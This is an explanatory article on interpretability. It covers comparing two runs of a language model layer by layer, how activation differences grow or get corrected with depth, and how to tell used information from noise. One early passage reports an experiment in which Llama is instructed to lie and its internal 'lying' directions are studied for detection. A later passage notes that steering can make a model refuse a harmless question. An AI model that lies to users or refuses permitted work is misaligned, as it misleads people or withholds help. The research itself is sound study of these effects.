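# Telling noise from used information in the activations of deep networks

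## Comparing two runs of a network layer by layer

A deep neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers, each of which produces an intermediate result. To learn how a network arrives at an answer, researchers often run it twice under slightly different conditions and compare the intermediate results layer by layer. These results usually differ, and the difference often grows towards the output. Part of the difference may cause the two answers to differ, while part may be a by-product of the computation that has no effect on the answer. Telling these parts apart is a problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

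In a typical comparison, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026, *Representations in Motion*) gave Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride" and instructed it to answer honestly in one run and to lie in the other. They recorded the model's internal state at each of its 32 layers and followed it along three directions. The honest and lying runs start close together, then diverge increasingly from around layer 9. From about the same layer, the direction that separates true statements from false ones begins to turn in the lying runs, until it points almost opposite to its counterpart in the honest runs.

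The answers differ too, but Yang and colleagues write that their experiments "do not directly establish a causal effect" of the drift on what the model answers, so the drift may not cause the lie.

### What a layer holds

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position in the text. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers. Bigger models have more layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 93 in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

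Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as follows, with x_l for the state that enters layer l:

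x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The residual stream is a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to it, any difference between two runs that a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer writes the opposite difference.

In some of the newest models, the residual stream is not a plain sum of layer outputs. In DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream into several parallel streams, with learned weights that mix them from layer to layer. According to Kimi's release announcement, Kimi K3 "selectively retrieves representations across depth rather than accumulating them uniformly". *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which each part of a layer takes in a mixture of earlier outputs with learned weights. Anyone comparing two runs of such a model has to say which vector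 they are comparing, because the full set of streams differs from the mixture that a layer takes in.

The equations above leave out normalisation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Either way, the layer's input depends on the vector's direction but hardly at all on its length. The residual stream keeps its length, because the step rescales only the copy that the layer reads.

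After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose "True" scores 12.3 and "False" scores 12.1, a margin of 0.2. A disturbance that adds 5 to both scores doesn't change their order, but one that lowers "True" by 0.15 and raises "False" by 0.15 reverses it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state that a model that always picks the top-scoring token changes its choice when a disturbance raises some competitor's score, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. The new token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so one flip can change the rest of the text.

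### The paired-run difference

For two matched runs A and B, the paired-run difference at layer l is

d_l = h_l(run A) − h_l(run B)

where h_l is the activation at layer l and at the same position in both runs. The runs may differ in their instruction, as in the lying example. They may also share every word of the prompt and differ in the number format of the arithmetic, or in whether the model has had further training.

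Two instructions rarely have the same number of tokens, so positions counted from the start of the text do not match between runs. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) ask a model "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" about the same stories, and compare activations at the final token of the input. Each story gives one pair of vectors, and a few thousand stories give enough pairs to separate the general effect of changing the question from its effect on a single story.

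Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, points out that a model generating freely from two prompts produces two different texts, so a difference between the activations may come from the prompts or only from the different words that followed them. Xiang therefore appends the same human-written continuation to both prompts and compares activations along that shared text. Any remaining difference must then come from the prompts. The lying example needs the same precaution. After one run has produced "True" and the other "False", the activations at later positions differ partly because the words do.

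### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure of d_l is its length, ‖d_l‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Activations tend to get longer with depth, which makes ‖d_l‖ hard to compare across layers. *PDTrim* (2025) lists typical activation lengths for Qwen2.5-7B that climb from 14 near the input to 620 near the output. A difference of length 10 is about 71 per cent of the activation length near the input and under 2 per cent near the output. The second measure, relative length, therefore divides ‖d_l‖ by the length of the activation in run B, the reference, giving ‖d_l‖ / ‖h_l(run B)‖.

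The third is cosine distance, which depends only on the directions of the two activations, not their lengths. It is one minus the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the activations divided by the product of their lengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine similarity because differences in length don't affect it. The cosine distance is 0 for activations that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular ones, and 2 for opposite ones.

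The measures can rank the same layers in quite different orders. Here are invented activations with only two entries each:

| Layer | Run B | Run A | Length of d | Relative length | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (10, 0) | (8, 6) | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Middle | (20, 0) | (40, 0) | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Late | (600, 0) | (600, 60) | 60 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The runs differ most in the late layer when measured by length, in the middle layer by relative length, and in the early layer by cosine distance. Relative length also depends on which run is the reference. Dividing by the length of run A would halve the middle layer's value to 0.5.

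Cosine distance can miss a difference in length that affects later layers, even when each layer normalises its input. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example in which multiplying a vector by five leaves its cosine similarity to another vector at 0.8. RMSNorm also removes differences in length, so it maps (20, 0) and (40, 0) to the same vector. But the residual stream keeps the original vectors. Suppose the next part of the network reads identical inputs in the two runs and therefore adds the same vector, (0, 20), to both. The results are (20, 20) and (40, 20), which have a cosine distance of about 0.05, so the following layer's inputs differ even after normalisation.

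The best measure may depend on depth. In the model Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared two ways of scoring features of an activation, one sensitive to length and one not. The length-sensitive score predicted causal effects better than the other at layer 9 but worse at layer 27.

Another way to judge the size of a difference between two runs is to compare it with how much the activations ordinarily vary when the surrounding text changes. Xiang argues that the size means little without this comparison, and so divides each entry of the difference by that entry's spread across many continuations. This helps determine whether anyone could detect the difference, but it does not settle whether the network uses it.

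### From size to effect

At the very end of the network, that last question has an exact answer. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as the final activation multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Let u_1 and u_2 be the columns of that matrix for two competing tokens. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the gap between their scores differs between the two runs by

d_L · (u_1 − u_2)

where L is the last layer. Only the component of d_L along u_1 − u_2 counts, and everything perpendicular to it leaves the gap alone, however large it is. Further back there is no such formula. The layers in between are nonlinear, attention carries parts of the difference to other positions, and what happens to a given component depends on the rest of the input.

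So researchers rely on experiments, which commonly use four tools. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to recover a piece of information from recorded activations. Ablation removes a component or a direction from an activation to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another run. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation during a run.

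Unlike the other three, the probe leaves the network unchanged. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish techniques that observe a model, which give evidence about what it represents, from techniques that intervene on it, which give evidence about what it uses. Information is readable if a probe can recover it, and used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way we would expect from that information. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, adopt a standard from neuroscience under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if the information in it is both readable and used.

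### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to mistake a by-product for a cause, which could easily happen in the lying experiment. The model sometimes told the truth when instructed to lie, and Yang and colleagues found that these failed lies were close to the successful ones along the direction that separates honest runs from lying runs. That part of the difference follows the instruction, whatever the model answers, so a lie detector built on it would detect instructions to lie. The turning of the true–false direction is a harder case because it does accompany lying. Yang and colleagues suggest that the turning and the lie have a common cause elsewhere in the network. If that is their only connection, undoing the turning would not stop the lie.

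The opposite error is to dismiss a small cause because a large by-product hides it. Suppose the difference at the last layer is (60, 0.5), the margin is 0.2, and the gap between the top two tokens depends only on the second entry. The 0.5 is enough to flip the answer if it narrows the gap. But deleting it would shorten the difference by only about 0.002, and none of the three measures would change much.

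Real networks can be similarly lopsided. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned to output both reliably, using the same kind of final step from activations to answer. But the easy property accounted for more than half of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify such data, keeps the directions with the most variance. In this network, the leading components clearly separate the inputs by the easy property but show little trace of the hard one, although the network's answers depend on both.

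## Why differences grow with depth, and when networks shrink them

A difference between two runs can get longer from layer to layer even if it has no effect on the answer. This follows from the way layers update the residual stream. Write F(h_l) for everything that layer l adds to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F(h_l)

If run B holds h_l and run A holds h_l + d_l, subtracting one update from the other gives

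d_(l+1) = d_l + F(h_l + d_l) − F(h_l)

The old difference carries over in full, and the layer adds whatever differs between its two outputs. For a small d_l, the added part is close to J_l d_l. Here J_l is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output number per unit change in each input number. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is,

d_(l+1) ≈ (I + J_l) d_l

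Each layer multiplies the difference by its own (I + J_l), so the effects compound. The formula covers a single position, but attention also adds differences from earlier positions.

Whether the difference gets longer depends on the direction of the layer's response. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, expand the squared length into three terms:

‖d_(l+1)‖² ≈ ‖d_l‖² + ‖J_l d_l‖² + 2 d_l · J_l d_l

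Only the last term can be negative. If the response J_l d_l is 32 per cent as long as the difference and perpendicular to it, the last term is zero and the difference grows by 5 per cent. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so a layer with no particular relation to the difference will tend to lengthen it slightly, and a layer can shrink it only if its weights oppose it.

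Small growth rates compound across layers. Over 32 layers, a difference grows by a factor of 1.05³² ≈ 4.8 if it increases by 5 per cent per layer, and by a factor of about 21 if it increases by 10 per cent.

### Activations get longer too

Researchers first reported in 2023 that activations lengthen with depth in a range of language models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the growth in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and explained why it should be expected. Normalisation gives every attention and feed-forward part an input of standard size, so in a freshly initialised network all their outputs have the same expected length. Adding outputs that point in unrelated directions lengthens the running sum, but by a smaller fraction each time. If each output has length 1 and is perpendicular to the sum so far, the fourth lengthens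 the sum by 15 per cent and the hundredth by half a per cent.

Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In the trained Llama model, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream held roughly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

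Because of this background growth, the length of a difference has to be compared with the length of the activations. If the activations also lengthen by 5 per cent per layer, a difference that ends up 4.8 times as long has the same relative length as at the start. If the difference carries over unchanged, its relative length falls to about a fifth, even though no layer has removed any of it. Its cosine distance falls to about one twenty-third, because for a small perpendicular difference the cosine distance is roughly half the square of the relative length. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations lengthen from 14 to 620, a difference has to grow 44-fold to keep its relative length.

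Longer activations also weaken what a later layer reads of a difference. Ferrando and colleagues describe normalisation geometrically, as a mapping of every activation onto a sphere. Moving an activation along its own radius doesn't change where it lands. For RMSNorm without its learned scale, Jaca and colleagues give the Jacobian as

(1 / rms(h)) × (I − h hᵀ / ‖h‖²)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the activation's entries. The bracket removes the radial part of the difference, which points along h, and the factor in front shrinks the rest. Take h = (20, 0) and d = (3, 4). The 3 disappears, and the 4 reaches the layer as 0.28. If h is (40, 0), the same difference reaches it as 0.14.

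McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, checked the 1/rms factor in gradients, which pass backwards through the same step during training. When they zeroed large entries of an activation one at a time, the product of the gradient's length and the activation's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95.

The residual stream still holds the radial part of the difference and the full length of the rest, so the difference can reach the output by addition even when later layers hardly respond to it. An experiment by Csordás and colleagues is consistent with this. They skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed them little, yet those layers mattered about as much for next-token prediction as earlier ones did.

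### Growth in theory and in measurement

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues analyzed such growth before transformers existed, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They studied networks with random weights and no residual stream, and derived a stretch factor for each layer: the variance of the weights (suitably scaled) times the average squared slope of the network's nonlinear function. Nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers if this factor is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The factor applies to squared length, so a value of 1.1 makes a small difference about 4.6 times as long over 32 layers.

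In the chaotic phase, the difference between the two runs eventually stops growing because their correlation settles at a fixed value. These results do not carry over directly to language models, which have trained weights and residual connections. Jaca and colleagues cite earlier work that found that residual connections turn exponential growth into slower, polynomial growth.

Jaca and colleagues ran a trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from many starting points close to one token's vector and measured the distance between the runs at each layer. The distance rose steeply in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network, and fell in the last layers. The results by layer looked the same in a second model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct.

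Jaca and colleagues also examined the parts of each layer separately. In every layer, the attention part and the feed-forward part each have some direction in which a small change to the input produces a larger change in the output. Normalisation counteracts this stretching.

In the level stretch, the length of the difference was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the initial difference doubles the later one. The network has no threshold in this range below which it erases small differences. The proportionality broke down only at a floor of about 0.0005, which matches the spacing of the 16-bit numbers in the computation. Below that, rounding error determines the size of the difference.

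The chaos in the paper's title mostly concerns generated text. In a typical pair, both runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their activations could shrink. Then one run picked a different token, and the distance jumped.

### Layers that undo earlier layers

Some shrinkage happens between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For unrelated vectors of 4,096 entries, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through training and visible by 21 per cent.

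When Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction varied roughly in proportion. The next layer cancelled some directions one for one and reinforced a smaller set of others. In the notation above, one-for-one cancellation means J_l d_l ≈ −d_l, so (I + J_l) d_l is close to zero.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and that the next layer removes the inappropriate ones. The corrections were most frequent at tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. A feature that lasts for only one layer may still have been used there, so the cancelled part cannot be assumed to be noise.

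In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a difference that shrinks but that the network still uses. They added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the run with one without the vector. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the runs returned towards 1, and the component of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

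Yet the model could often identify the sentence where the vector had been added. With ten sentences and an injection in an early layer, it was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. With five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the change in attention pointed to the right sentence in all 32 attention heads of layer 3. Attention had apparently carried the information to the final position before the disturbance faded. Measuring only the component along the added vector would not have revealed this.

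### Plateaus and basins

Networks damp larger changes in a different way. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the activation after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations, and moved the blend in small steps from one to the other.

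The final activation barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The flat stretches are activation plateaus, regions around a natural activation where small changes barely affect later layers. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was closer to a straight line, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both prompts' activations lie in the same region.

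Training produces these plateaus. The curves were nearly straight in randomly initialised models, and they sharpened with training and model size. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT and Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction between adjacent layers in those two families, so that correction can't be the general explanation for the plateaus.

Building an activation from the features found in natural activations is not enough to produce a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports tests on activations assembled from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a few features out of many. These synthetic activations had no plateaus like those around real ones.

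To map the same landscape, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew a circle of equally long vectors through an activation, sent it through several layers, and measured where the layers stretched or compressed it. Natural activations sat in basins, where the layers pull nearby points together, and a ridge of strong stretching separated one natural activation from another. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance generally shared a single basin. In all the models they tested, the researchers could use the height of the ridge to distinguish natural pairs from synthetic ones almost perfectly.

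Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations and followed them forward. These tended to get shorter at first, whereas natural activations get longer. Over further layers, the synthetic activations' growth approached the natural rate. They interpreted this as error correction, but a natural growth rate doesn't show that an activation has returned to where it would have been without the disturbance, because it may have settled in a different basin.

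Steering seems to work this way. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at the first position of the response into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The activations at later positions then fell into the refusal basin too. So the same dynamics that shrink a small difference within a basin can preserve or enlarge one that crosses a ridge into another basin.

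### Do networks favour particular directions?

If networks correct errors, they must separate errors from content. Many researchers think that language models use superposition, representing more concepts than their activations have dimensions by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly. Each active concept then causes small false readings along the directions of other concepts, and theory predicts that a network computing this way must suppress these false readings while staying sensitive to the concept directions.

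Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a test of this prediction. They rotate an activation a towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

Here u is the unit vector along the component of the chosen direction perpendicular to a. They do this at layer 2 and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves this later activation past a set threshold.

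They then compare two directions with mixtures of the two. Let α_1 and α_2 be the breaking angles for the pure directions, and α the breaking angle for a mixture that lies at an angle φ from the first towards the second. They fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α_1)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α_2)^p = 1

When p = 2, a mixture of directions breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. When p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger rotation. If the pure directions are equally sensitive, the sine of the rotation angle must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large for an even mixture. This is 5 per cent larger for p = 2.3 and 41 per cent larger in the limit of large p, where each direction has an independent threshold.

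The value 2 matters because a response with p = 2 is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has dimensions. It can't be more sensitive to a larger number of concept directions than to all the directions between them.

For the concept directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the differences between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They did the same for sentiment, verb tense, and natural and programming languages. They also tried directions from a search for large downstream effects, known as MELBO, and features from a sparse autoencoder. The results for Google's Gemma-2-9B were:

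| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept differences | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Averaged differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

Differences between unrelated texts are the strictest control, because they share the statistics of real activation differences and lack only a common concept. The result for concept directions also held in five other open-weight models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and several changes to the method. Gradually rotating the concept directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.

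The true value of p may be higher than 2.3, because concept directions estimated from sentences probably don't match the true directions exactly. In a small artificial network whose features are known exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two other explanations for their results. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness learned in training rather than error correction. Or natural activations might lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and the layers might push disturbed activations back onto it without favouring fixed directions. Under either explanation, the gap between concept directions and controls remains. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave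 like features, so a high p may be necessary for a feature but isn't sufficient.

### The argument from survival

These findings invite a shortcut. If networks damp noise, then a difference that reaches the last layers must matter. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Networks shrink every difference that they do not use.
2. This difference did not shrink on its way to the last layers.
3. Therefore the network uses it.

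The conclusion follows from the premises only if the shrinking has no exceptions, but it has many. Jaca and colleagues introduced small perturbations that carried no message, and these were longer in the middle of the network than at the start. The final layers then shrank them, with no sign of a cut-off. The preference for concept directions is also a matter of degree, because with an exponent of 2.3 an even mixture is only about 5 per cent harder to detect downstream than a pure direction.

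Even perfect error correction would preserve whatever the network represents, whether or not the current answer depends on it, so information that survives correction is not necessarily used. Suppose two prompts ask for the capital of France, one formally and one casually. A network may well represent the tone through every layer, because tone often affects the next word, and still answer "Paris" both times for reasons unrelated to tone.

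It is also hard to show that a difference survived. Finding a difference at layer 5 and another at layer 30 doesn't show that they are the same. When the prompts differ, attention can read the differing words again at every layer, so one difference may fade while another takes its place. A difference can also keep its length while its length relative to the activation falls by four-fifths, as the arithmetic of growing activations showed.

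A difference may survive and change the output without carrying the information attributed to it. Hahami and colleagues asked their model whether it had detected an injected concept. With a strong injection at layer 0, the score of "YES" relative to "NO" rose by 3.19 on this question, and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection pushed the model towards "YES" whatever the question was, so the rise on the first question is not evidence of detection.

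A difference's survival to the last layers could still be weak evidence that the network uses it. Suppose 90 per cent of used differences survive and 60 per cent of unused ones do. Seeing a difference survive would then multiply the odds that it is used by 1.5, so a probability of 50 per cent would rise to 60 per cent. None of the studies above measured these two rates, so the real factor is unknown.

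### Why some studies find growth and others recovery

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Here is an invented difference, perpendicular to the reference activation, at three depths:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Length of the difference | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Relative length | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Cosine similarity of the runs | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
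| Component along the original direction | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Someone who measures the length of the difference will report that it tripled, while someone who measures cosine similarity, or the component along the original direction, will report that the network recovered. Hahami and colleagues based their finding of recovery on the last two measures, neither of which gives the length of the whole difference. Their injected vector may have shrunk, or part of it may have rotated into other directions while the activations around it got longer.

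The size of the perturbation also matters. Jaca and colleagues used tiny perturbations, for which almost any smooth function looks linear, while Janiak and colleagues went all the way from one prompt's activation to another's. The two results are compatible because the weak response on a plateau can still be proportional to a small disturbance. Two runs should tend to converge if they are inside the same basin, but should separate if they are on opposite sides of a ridge. This may be part of why differences between prompts with different meanings often grow.

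Direction can matter more than either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that changes along the most sensitive directions affected the output probabilities up to about 70 times as strongly as changes along the least sensitive.

The effect of a change also depends on the layer where it is made, even when its length is the same. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested this in 72 cases by moving the activation at one of six layers towards its value in a clean run, by the same distance at every layer. The move improved the output margin by an average of 0.023 at layer 40, 0.269 at layer 52, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. The improvement was smallest at layer 40, even though the gap between the runs was shortest there in every case and the move therefore closed the largest share of it.

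## What counts as noise and what counts as signal

In engineering, noise usually means random variation, such as the slightly different readings from two measurements of the same voltage. A forward pass, a single run of an input through all the layers, has no such variation because the same input, weights and arithmetic produce the same activations every time. Every part of the difference in activations between paired runs therefore has a definite cause. Chatbots vary their answers because the software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities after the forward pass has ended.

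So whether part of a difference is noise depends on which variable and which output we are studying. In the lying experiment, the variable might be whether the prompt asks for a lie, and the output might be the choice between "True" and "False". The signal is the part of the difference that carries the variable and transmits its effect to the output. The rest is noise. Some noise has no effect on the output, and some changes it without carrying the variable, as when a rounding error flips a close decision.

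Four properties of a difference are easy to confuse: its size, the information it carries, whether that information is readable, and whether it is used. The standard measure of information is mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The distinction between readable and used information is familiar from neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

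### A network with two numbers

These properties can occur separately, as in a toy network whose state is a pair of numbers (a, b). Each of its three layers leaves a unchanged and doubles b, and the output is the sign of a. For the inputs (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), the final states are (0.1, 8) and (−0.1, −8), and the outputs are plus and minus.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the runs at the start | 0.2 | 2 |
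| Difference after three layers | 0.2 | 16 |
| Information about which input came in | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Readable by a simple threshold at zero | yes | yes |
| Effect of swapping it between the final states | both outputs flip | none |

Here b is noise, even though the difference in b grows eightfold and predicts the output perfectly. The signal is a, whose difference never grows and contributes 0.04 to a final squared difference of 256.04, or about 0.016 per cent. Someone looking for the largest difference, the fastest-growing one or the best predictor would have no reason to choose a.

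More varied inputs would help. Adding (0.1, −1) and (−0.1, 1) stops b from predicting the output. But real prompts often don't cover every combination of properties, and two properties that always occur together will both predict the answer.

### Depth adds no information to the whole state

The growth of b might suggest that the network learns more about its input as it goes along. It can't. Let X be the input and H_l the whole state at layer l, meaning the activations at all positions. Since H_(l+1) depends on nothing but H_l and the fixed weights,

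I(X; H_(l+1)) ≤ I(X; H_l)

By the data-processing inequality, a layer can lose information about the input but can't add any. Once a layer maps two different states to the same state, no later layer can separate the two inputs, because identical states going in give identical states coming out. Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making*, conclude that further layers in a deep network typically leave less information about the input.

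A difference that grows across the whole state has therefore grown in size or in accessibility, which is how easily a simple probe can recover the information it carries. Accessibility can improve a great deal without any new information. For example, no weighted sum of two binary inputs x and y, compared with a threshold, can tell in all four cases whether exactly one of them is 1. But a layer can compute z = max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and then x + y − 2z is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear probe therefore fails before this layer and succeeds after it.

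The inequality limits the information in all positions together, but a single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. Suppose two prompts have the same length, differ only in their second word and end in the same token. At the input to the first layer, the activations at the final position are identical. A few layers later they may differ, and that difference carries information about the second word that this position did not have before.

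It also applies to the last step, from the final activation to the logits and from the logits to the answer. A probe can often recover the right answer from the final activation when the model gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a counterexample to show that the logits may still contain the right answer in such cases. The correct label Z is 0 or 1, the final state is Z, and the two logits are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is −2 or −1, so the network always answers 0. A probe on the final state is right on every error, but so is a decoder that reads the second logit, so the information is lost only when the network picks the larger logit.

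Ravulapalli and Chadha then looked for a real loss in the language model Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that pair six names with tasks and ask for one of the tasks. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, a decoder given the final activation did no better than one given the logits. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because the decoders were right on only 14 and 18 per cent of those trials, about as often as guessing among the six tasks would be.

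### Four things that go by the name of noise

Rounding error arises because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. It carries no information about the prompt's meaning, but it can change the network's answer.

Interference arises when concepts share dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Suppose the activation is a sum of concept directions f_j, each of length 1, with strengths x_j. A reading along the direction of concept i gives

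h · f_i = x_i + Σ x_j (f_j · f_i), summed over all other concepts j

The sum on the right is interference. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. If 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and leave a false reading of about 10/64, or 0.16. The same text always gives the same false reading, so it isn't random. It is noise for concept i, but the vectors that produce it may be signal for other concepts.

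Researchers disagree about how common superposition is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition does not explain the best-known neurons with mixed meanings, which came from the early image model InceptionV1, and blamed the model's architecture and weak interpretability tools instead. With later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

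*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), counts how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5 per cent against 37.9), but about twenty times as many. The number matters for interference in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. The vectors that the neurons add must therefore overlap, even if every neuron has a single clear function, and more of them overlap at once when more neurons are active.

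In the toy network, b holds real but unused information. The information is accurate and often easy to read, but this output does not depend on it.

Sampling error comes from the analyst's use of a limited number of prompts rather than from the network itself. If an analyst estimates the general effect of an instruction by averaging the paired-run difference over n prompts, and each of the difference's 4,096 entries varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average has a length of about √(4096/n). For 100 prompts, that length is 6.4, so if the true effect has length 5, the estimate contains more error than effect. Using more prompts reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce interference or unused information that recurs with every instruction.

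### The behavioural null space

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a formal definition of a change that has no effect. Let ψ be the rest of the network from some layer onwards, and X a set of activations at that layer. The behavioural null space is

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

The simplest case is a single weight matrix W. Since W(x + v) = Wx + Wv, adding v to the input x does not change the output exactly when Wv = 0, whatever x is. These vectors form a linear subspace, so doubling one gives another.

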